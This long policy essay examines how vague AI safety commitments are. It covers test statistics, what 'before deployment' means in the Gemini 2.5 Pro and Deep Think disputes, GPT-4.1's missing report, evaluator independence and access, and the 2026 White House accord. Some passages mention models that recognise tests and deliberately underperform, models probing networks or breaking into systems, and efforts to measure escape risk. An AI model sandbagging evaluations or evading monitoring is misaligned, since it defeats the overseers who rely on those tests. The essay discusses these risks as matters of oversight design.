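The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches that require very different amounts of work. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares the new model with an older one. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer already considered safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new model is safe enough too. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a long sequence of steps in an attack,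 with and without the model.

The three employees' note resembles a relative capability assessment because it compares the new model with last year's, as the industry's method allows. But the employees had scores only for the old model. A company could still defend the note as a "risk assessment" more easily than as "testing", because nobody ran the new model.

An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone other than those responsible for the work. In a demanding audit, the examiner repeats some of the developer's tests and assesses whether those tests could have detected the danger, while a lax audit covers only the paperwork. If a developer's procedure calls for 100 test questions, the examiner in a lax audit can confirm that staff asked all 100 and filed the answers, and the developer will pass even if the questions were useless for detecting the danger.

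The White House accord of September 2026 allows either adversarial testing or a narrower check of existing controls. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must partner with an independent external "auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company itself decides what they are intended to do. An evaluator who attacked the model for a month would satisfy this wording, but so would an auditor who spent a week reading logs to confirm that very modest controls worked as designed. One signatory has gone well beyond this minimum. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access.

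Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on time may therefore spend a month without settled standards to audit against. The companies set no date for finishing an audit.

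People who sell audits had already asked for more. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) alleged a loophole in the accord, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) called for rules for auditors. Both authors have a commercial interest in such rules, but the point about missing criteria still holds.

### The words in seven instruments

None of the main commitments and laws defines its activity word in its own text. The lightest practice that fits the wording is often very light:

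| Instrument | Activity word | Does it define the word? | Lightest practice that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | "Red-teaming" in the full text, "security testing" in the fact sheet | No | A brief adversarial search by staff and another by outsiders |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Safety testing" and "evaluations" | No | Nothing specific, since it sets companies no task |
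| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "Assess", with evaluations and red teaming mentioned elsewhere | No | A written judgement before deployment and a brief adversarial search |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None in the declaration; testing in the companies' separate commitments | No, and companies choose their methods | Some extra testing in an under-represented language |
| White House accord, 2026 | "Monitor" for the company, "assessments" for the outsider | No, though it lists what to monitor and assess | Basic monitoring, and an outsider's check that it works as the company intended |
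| California's SB 53 | Largely the words of each company's own framework | The company can | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Model evaluation", including adversarial testing | No; the Code of Practice fills in the details | An evaluation of the model with some documented adversarial testing |

Only the 2023 White House text and Article 55 clearly require an adversarial search by name. The Seoul text requires one indirectly, through its reference to best practices. The accord is newer than all three and covers more of a company's organisation, including an internal team and a board committee, but its reported wording would let a company comply without ever trying to make its model misbehave.

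The table can't show how much of an activity a company must do, because the texts rarely specify it. For testing, at least, we can calculate how much difference the missing numbers make.

### What a clean result can show

If a model gives dangerous help in response to a fraction *p* of a certain kind of request, the chance that an evaluator gets only harmless answers to *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a test with no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

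If a model gives no dangerous answers in 100 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. If it gives none in 10,000 trials, the bound is about 0.03%. Over a million similar requests from the public, the smaller test is compatible with up to about 30,000 dangerous answers and the larger one with up to about 300. A developer who ran either test could truthfully say that it tested the model and found no failures, and either test would satisfy a promise of "testing".

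Kaur calculated how often a model with a real problem would pass. These are the chances that a test finds no harmful output at all, if the trials are independent:

| True rate of harmful outputs | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
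| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur checked has 2,100. If a harm occurs once in a hundred requests, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If it occurs once in a thousand, an evaluator needs nearly 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites has.

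The same arithmetic limits how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful outputs at a rate *p* or at half that rate. After a clean run of *n* prompts, the evaluator should multiply the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ, the ratio of the chances of a clean run at the two rates. With 520 prompts and a *p* of 1%, the ratio is about 0.07, so the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. With a *p* of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability drops only to about 44%. Rescoring or repackaging the same results adds no further evidence in either case.

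Evaluators can run more trials, but Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that is feasible. If none of those trials produces the harm, that result still can't halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, a developer would need some other kind of evidence. Nobody knows whether help with biological weapons is that rare, and Kaur doesn't claim that it is.

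Benchmarks still have some value, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to calling them worthless. For a harm with a rate of 1%, a run of 520 prompts without a failure is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, when both are used to compare the same two hypotheses. The mathematics is elementary, and some of it dates from 1983. The harm rates are weaker support for the argument, because developers have published so few that Kaur had to assume them.

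Real tests usually do worse than these figures, because the trials aren't independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse its siblings. With 25 prompts per template and even a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 10,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (Those were ordinary queries. The prompts might be closer to what a real attacker would write, but no large public collection of attacks exists to check.)

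It isn't obvious what counts as a trial. The model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users because responses are what they receive. Kaur would count an expert's day of a hundred probes, each building on the last, as one trial.

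### Elicitation

The harm rate in these formulas depends on both the model and how well the evaluators elicit what it can do. If 10,000 trials with naive prompts produce no harmful output, the bound of 0.03% applies only to naive prompts. Somebody who retrains the model slightly, words prompts more cleverly or connects it to better tools might get dangerous help on most attempts. The Frontier Model Forum lists all three techniques as suitable for a maximal capability evaluation, though it recommends matching them to what a plausible attacker could do.

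Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and their method never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that probability to 9% if the method would expose the ability 90% of the time, but only to 47% if it would expose the ability 10% of the time. Yet several published safety frameworks contain no commitment on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities during testing.

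Skilled elicitation can also take much less work than a huge benchmark. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests. The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two percentages. A campaign that succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model would look impressive in a system card but provide no evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

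Developers could measure how well their elicitation works by first trying it on a model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. Even a reported success rate would be optimistic if the model that the developer is about to release could recognise a test and deliberately underperform, because the method would then fail on that model despite working on the reference model.

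## Before deployment: when an evaluation is due and for which model

Even a thorough test comes too late for some purposes if the model has already been released. Governments and company leaders discussed this problem at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, described the outcome as an agreement to work together on testing new models before release. The UK's new AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) was to do the British share of the work.

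In April 2024, Politico reported that the institute had not received the access it expected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let it test new models before release, and Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. But a company can agree that models need assessment before deployment without promising to give one to a particular institute by a particular date. "Pre-deployment access" can also mean receiving a model either two months or two days before launch, and two days leaves little time for testing.

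### Five dates for one deadline

"Before deployment" sounds like a firm deadline, but a developer usually lets people use a model in stages. "Release" normally means making the model available to somebody outside the company. "Deployment" can mean the same thing, or it can mean putting the model to any real use, including by the company's own staff. Here is an invented schedule for one model:

| Stage | Who can use the model | Starts | Last day to evaluate if this stage is "deployment" |
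|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees, for their own work | 1 February | 31 January |
| Limited testing | A few invited outsiders | 1 March | 28 February |
| Experimental release | Anyone, with a warning that the model is unfinished | 1 April | 31 March |
| Preview | Anyone, or any developer, often with limits on use | 1 May | 30 April |
| General availability | Everyone, as a finished product | 1 July | 30 June |

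The deadline moves by five months depending on which stage counts as deployment. Companies choose their own stage labels, which have no fixed meaning across the industry, so a company that promised only to evaluate "before deployment" has a lot of control over when the evaluation is due.

There are good reasons to test more lightly at the early stages. The Frontier Model Forum lists a deployment's reversibility among the factors that can affect when an assessment is needed. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Still, switching off a model doesn't take back any dangerous instructions it has already given out. Some risks also begin with internal use, since thieves can steal a model before the company releases it.

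### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out that the announcement didn't mention safety. Google published no model card with the release. Within days it had rolled the model out to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, according to TIME.

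On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had carried out internal "development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release and that a report was on its way (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Assurance evaluations are Google's name for tests by staff outside the team that built the model. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the release was "experimental". She said that Google releases such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and publishes the card at the full launch, and that it had already run safety tests. Google thus cited the model's experimental status only as a reason to delay the report, not to skip testing.

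The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google listed the evaluations it had run "prior to release", including some under its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons. It published no results from the framework evaluations. The only safety figures were five automated comparisons with an older model, on matters such as content policy and the tone of refusals.

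Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety testing or had adopted a policy of holding back results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

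On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results on severe risks. It updated the card again on 9 May. That version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached none of the "critical capability levels", the framework's thresholds for severe risk. The model did reach an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

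A footnote in the May card also shows that the label "experimental" had meant little. Google explains there that the model it had previously called "Preview" was the Experimental model of 25 March, so it had released the same model under two names, first without a card and then with one.

Google also did not disclose at first whether the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5. The model card of 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them, and that the UK institute and other third parties, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had checked the model. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

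British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They also asked for a set timeline for safety reports, the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests.

### The Seoul commitments applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro

The lawmakers' case rested mainly on two of the numbered commitments. In commitment I, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. In commitment VIII, it promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks. In its briefing, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of commitment I and of explicitly violating commitment VIII. The distinction is sensible because the two complaints differ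 a good deal in strength.

Under commitment I, the release on 25 March was a deployment in any ordinary sense of the word, so Google's defence has to be that it had already assessed the risks. Google did claim to have tested the model, but it's less clear that it had finished the tests for severe risks. The statement of 2 April mentioned development and assurance evaluations but not the Frontier Safety Framework, though it introduced the evaluations with "including", so the list may have been incomplete. According to the card of 16 April, the framework's tests were done "prior to release", but the card was for the Preview, so "release" could mean the one in March or the one in April.

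In the May card, Google also based its confidence on its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, which it took to show that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose severe risk begins at 100 on some scale and Google sets its early warning at 70. If models gain at most 30 points between regular rounds of testing, any model developed between rounds will stay below 100, provided the last one tested was below 70. Google therefore tests at regular intervals, and also after exceptional jumps in capability, instead of before every release. The method fails if a model improves faster than expected and nobody notices in time.

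Like Google, the imaginary firm whose three employees filed a note relied on its previous model. Google's inference was much better, because it had real test results and a safety margin, and it eventually tested Gemini 2.5 itself. But the wording allows a generous reading of "assess", on which a company can assess one model by testing another, and Google would have needed that reading too if it had released Gemini 2.5 based only on the older tests.

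The UK institute's late access changes little here. Under commitment I, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments. AGORA's copy of the commitments defines the home government as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. For Google that is the United States, even though DeepMind is based in London. The UK institute is therefore just one of the evaluators whose results Google might have considered, and the text doesn't require Google to give it anything before release. The lawmakers had a good argument that Google should have given the institute access before release, but a weaker one that it had promised to.

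Google has a harder time showing that it kept commitment VIII. The words "if at all" mean that a company with no outside testers has to say so, so a company can't comply by staying silent. Google published a risk report in April that didn't address the role of governments, left direct questions from reporters unanswered, and gave a proper answer only in late August. On a fair reading, it was failing to keep the commitment during those months. Google could reply, correctly, that commitment VIII sets no deadline, doesn't require an explanation for each model and doesn't specify who must receive it. That gives it a technical defence, but the commitment has no clear purpose if a company can ignore the question for months.

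Google was later more open about outside testing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with the UK institute and named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers of its models, including the newer Gemini 3.

### A promise to report, with no date

The complaint about the missing model card depends on different promises. At the White House in 2023, Google promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". In Seoul it promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and limitations, and it had agreed to a similar line in a G7 code of conduct in October 2023. None of these passages sets a deadline, so Google's defenders can fairly argue that it didn't miss one.

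Taken literally, though, the same argument would excuse a report published ten years later, when nobody used the model any more, and nobody thinks the companies promised that. When a contract sets no deadline, courts commonly imply a reasonable time, which depends on the promise's purpose and how much work remains.

Two considerations favour a short delay between a model's release and its safety report. People need the report while they are deciding whether to use or restrict the model. Under the White House text, the report should also include the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", so a company that tests on time already has those results on release day and only has to write them up.

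Other companies' practice is less conclusive, because it shows no settled custom of publishing a card on the day a model is released. Transformer contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had published cards alongside their models. But OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish the safety report for its research tool Deep Research in February 2025, as long as Google took for its first card. And xAI had published nothing on its July model, Grok 4, by late August.

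A grace period also has some merit. If a company must publish its report on launch day, it may rush its tests or take its safety staff away from more useful work to finish the document. A promise to publish within a month of public access would have avoided both the rush and the dispute. Google's first card would have met that deadline, but the version with the results on severe risks would have missed it by three days.

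So the wording allowed a delay of a few weeks. It gives much less support to Google's claim that the report wasn't due because the release was experimental. The White House promise applies to a "public release", and a model that hundreds of millions of people can use for free has been released to the public, whatever its label. The promise also covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier, and Google was advertising this one as the leader, so the model was in scope by Google's own account. If the duty to report began only when a company declared its product finished, the company could postpone the report indefinitely by never declaring it finished.

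Google has also separated the model card from a more detailed technical report, which it publishes once per model family after general availability. The Gemini 2.5 report seems to have come out in late June, about three months after the public got access to the model.

### When an update needs a new evaluation

Once a model has been evaluated, the developer has to decide how much it can change before it needs another evaluation. A "new model" can mean one trained from scratch, any version that has been trained further, or whatever the company sells under a new name. "Significant release" is even vaguer, because the companies that used the phrase in their White House commitments didn't say how to measure significance.

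A developer can improve what users get without training a new model from scratch, by training an existing model further, letting it reason for longer before answering, or connecting it to better tools. A duty that applies only to new models may not cover these changes. Bankston worried about this when Google announced one full report per model family, because versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original.

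However, repeating every test after each small change would be wasteful. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May 2025, it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and relied on the March version's results for the other risks. On one set of 48 hacking challenges, the update solved 22 and the March version solved 21. Relying on the older results looks reasonable in that case, but it becomes a problem when the change is large.

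### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini reasons at greater length about hard problems. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of it for Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. (Some of that gap may be due to the mode and not the update, since 31.1% was the score of the ordinary model.)

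Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version then in force, required a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". California's SB 53 had taken effect in January, so failing to follow the framework could have legal consequences.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first said Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google had published those in November 2025 in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety evaluations, and that these supported the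 decision to launch.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google gave it a separate model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google referred to the evaluation of its predecessor. The inference is probably right, because Google called the new model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think update in its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

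Google's first answer may still be true in a narrow sense. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and "running on" Gemini 3 Pro could include running on a model developed from it. But anyone who asked whether the old tests still applied would have taken the answer to mean that the underlying model hadn't changed.

The increase was material. Google called the Deep Think release a "major update" and reported that 3.1 Pro "significantly outperforms" its predecessor. Google had also treated earlier versions of Deep Think as worth checking separately. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for the previous generation, and it announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think before subscribers did.

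Google still had two defences under the framework. First, the passage on updates requires Google to make an assessment but not to publish it. Second, Google need not repeat the steps of an assessment "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", and Google decides whether it is. The second defence is rather circular here, because the framework's reason for requiring a new assessment is that a material change in capability may invalidate the old one.

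Whether Google needed that second defence depends on when it did the full evaluation, which it hasn't disclosed. The 3.1 Pro card reports that this evaluation, "focusing on Deep Think mode", found that the model reached none of the critical levels. If Google finished it before 12 February, it followed its framework and merely published a week late. If Google did it afterwards and had run only lighter checks before the launch, it was relying on the exception, and the wording only weakly supports doing so.

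The results suggest that a large gain in reasoning need not bring a similar gain in danger. The card reports that Deep Think mode did considerably worse on cybersecurity than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of the extra computation. On a set of AI research tasks, however, the model averaged 1.27 times the human score, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also almost always passed three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had passed consistently. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it reached the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but no critical level. But Google could hardly have inferred these results from the November report.

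### Google's new definitions

Two months later, Google rewrote the passage. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, a later version of a model needs a further full assessment if two conditions hold. As before, the model must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google must now also believe that the increase could materially undermine its justification for considering the risks acceptable. The older version gave that concern only as the reason for the rule.

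Under the new wording, Google could agree that a jump from 31.1% to 84.6% was material and still skip the full assessment if it believed the jump didn't affect its safety case. Google does commit to checking new versions for material changes after each round of further training, and it may run light versions of its danger tests as part of those checks. But outsiders can look up a benchmark score much more easily than they can find out what Google believed.

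Version 3.1 also has a glossary that would have settled part of the earlier dispute. It defines an "external deployment" as any release to entities outside Google, and requires an assessment of a new frontier model before its first one. The only exception, which a governance body inside Google must approve, is for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. Under these rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental would clearly have needed an assessment before 25 March 2025, despite its "Experimental" label. But the glossary sets no date for publishing the results.

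Versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. If Google developed Gemini 3.1 Pro without a new foundational training run, as the phrase "based on Gemini 3 Pro" suggests, then 3.1 Pro is an update under this definition and would need a full assessment only if it met both conditions.

Google also made a smaller change to how it describes its early-warning thresholds, from "significantly below" the critical levels in the May 2025 card to "marginally earlier" in the new glossary. This could be loose drafting, but if the margin is smaller, Google has less reason to assume that the next model is safe without testing it. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

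### GPT-4.1

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it avoided the question of timing by announcing that it would publish no safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks.

The published scores support OpenAI on this point. In the May version of its own card, Google compared GPT-4.1 with several competitors, using figures mostly from the developers. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while o3 scored 83.3%. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and o3 69.1%. GPT-4.1 was behind o3 on all six benchmarks with scores for both models. It was also behind Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on all six, so the comparison doesn't depend on OpenAI's choice of its own best models.

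That puts GPT-4.1 outside the White House commitments and also outside the Seoul commitments, which cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The wording clearly allowed OpenAI to publish nothing, and this explanation fits the text best of all those the companies gave.

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of the problem with requiring evaluations only for "frontier" models. A model can fall in the rankings when a competitor releases something better, without any change in what it can help somebody do. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose safety evaluation had found certain risks that OpenAI judged to be below its threshold for withholding a model. GPT-4.1 could in principle have crossed that threshold and still not counted as frontier, because o3 was better.

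OpenAI could have made a better argument from the safety report it did publish that same week, for o3 and o4-mini. If those stronger models were safe enough to release, the weaker GPT-4.1 probably was too. The industry already accepts this kind of relative capability assessment, and this one might well have been sound. But a model that is weaker on average can be stronger at a particular task, and the o3 results don't show how well GPT-4.1's own safeguards work. OpenAI would have had to compare the models on the dangerous tasks themselves, and it could have published the result in a page or two.

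## External and independent: who does the evaluating

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report, and Google decided which of its old tests still applied to Gemini. An obvious remedy is to bring in somebody else, and recent commitments often call for evaluators who are "external", "independent" or both. An external evaluator doesn't work for the company, while an independent one can also reach and report unwelcome conclusions without the company stopping or punishing the evaluator.

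"External" describes both a contractor who spends three days typing questions into a chatbot and the six people from METR who now work inside Anthropic. In April 2025, Google could truthfully mention outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro without readers knowing who the testers were or what they had seen.

### Six parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who selects it, who sets the scope of its work, who controls publication, and what access and qualifications it has. A company can allow independence on some of these points and limit it on others.

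METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment in 2026 but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could afford to work unpaid because it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

An evaluator's ties to an AI company can be personal as well as financial. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic, quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The comparison is fair, but AI evaluation is such a small field that banning friendships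 might leave few competent people to do the work.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions would let a company pay its evaluators, but not in a way that depends on their findings. They would also exclude any organisation that the company owns or governs, or that does other significant business with the company. A consultancy that helps clients adopt the company's models might fail that last condition.

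Under the letter's terms, the company still selects its evaluators, so it can pick a lenient one or drop a difficult one when the contract ends. The signatories try to limit this by asking each company to work with several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them say where they disagree. They also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

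The scope of an evaluation is easier to overlook. If a company asks an evaluator to test only for hacking skills, the evaluator can truthfully report no serious problems with a model that would help someone grow a pathogen. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, warns that customers may mistake these limited findings for a broader endorsement.

Control over publication changes what a favourable report is worth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that a good evaluator would find the flaw 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If one evaluator publishes whatever it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to about 29%. Now suppose the company quietly commissions three such evaluators, who work separately, and can suppress any report it dislikes. Even if the flaw exists, the company will have at least one clean report to publish 78%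 of the time. A reader who sees a clean report should then lower the chance of a flaw only to about 44%. (These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on anyone lying.)

The last part is qualifications, which an external evaluator does not necessarily have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner built all four of the tests in which the company's models broke into real systems, and a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

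### What each level of access can show

Access has received the most technical attention. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors of leading models had mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they could query a model and read its answers. The paper compared this with "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company trained, tested and deployed it.

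| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a clean result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Try to get harmful answers, as a customer could | The safeguards held against these attempts | The refusals may hide a dangerous ability |
| Queries with safeguards off | Measure what the model does when it doesn't refuse | The ability didn't appear with these prompts and tools | Better prompts or further training might bring it out |
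| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further, for example to stop it refusing | Modest retraining didn't bring the ability out | A determined attacker might train it for longer |
| Weights | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | A much wider search found nothing | Nobody can yet fully interpret those calculations |
| Internal documents and staff | Check how the company tested and guards the model | The company's claims fit its records | The records may be incomplete, and the model may behave differently |

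Access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, makes searching for attacks much faster. If an attacker can replace any word in a 20-word prompt with one of 50,000 others, there are a million possible single-word changes. An evaluator who can only query the model has to try them one at a time. An evaluator with the weights can roughly estimate the effect of all of them in a single calculation, then test the most promising.

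Fine-tuning helps an evaluator distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that refuses or deliberately underperforms, because further training can sometimes remove the refusals or recover the hidden ability.

Companies can object that outsiders with access to the weights might leak them, and that a thief could then remove the model's safeguards. Evaluators do get attacked; METR disclosed in 2026 that someone had stolen one of its keys to public models and that attackers later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues anticipated the objection and proposed technical, physical and legal measures to prevent leaks. For example, a company can let evaluators run their analyses on its own machines, so they never need a copy of the weights.

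Query access has some value because most attackers have the same access, and attacks developed on openly available models sometimes work on closed ones. But I think a clean result can only support a claim about how the model responds to queries, not about what someone who stole the model could do with it.

Later writers have accepted that access matters but questioned whether it is enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could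 verify. On that view, even an auditor with full access would have no agreed criteria to apply.

Casper has since signed a letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum asks for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. This includes access to systems, data, tools and offices, as well as candid private conversations with staff. The Forum also asks evaluators to disclose what access they had. Casper and colleagues had called for the same disclosure in 2024, because readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see.

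### The White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to use outsiders but settled very little about them. Basu describes the text as one page long and deliberately light-touch. Its four layers, as Mascellino sets them out, are:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
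2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a model starts probing a network it shouldn't touch, the monitoring should raise an alarm. The internal team should already have checked that such alarms work, and the outside reviewer should have checked the team's conclusion. The board committee should then hear about the incident and see that someone fixes the cause. This is a sensible design, and it lets the outside reviewer report to someone other than the managers whose work is under review.

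But the design depends on the outside evaluator, and Desai points out that the signatories didn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might give a team full access and let it publish freely, while the other might hire the firm that helped design its controls, limit the review to a few documents and keep the report private. Schellman sells such assessments, but anyone can check the text of the commitments and see that these definitions are missing.

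Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

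Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Public blame is therefore the main sanction for breaking commitments he called "morally binding". People can blame a company for breaking a promise that no court would enforce, but only if they know what it promised, and a company that hired a weak auditor could say it had kept its promise.

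There is a reasonable case for starting with a short pledge anyway. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord "a start". Congress was at an impasse, so the realistic alternative may have been no agreement at all. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If Cotra is right about the science, a detailed audit protocol written in September might have been a bad one.

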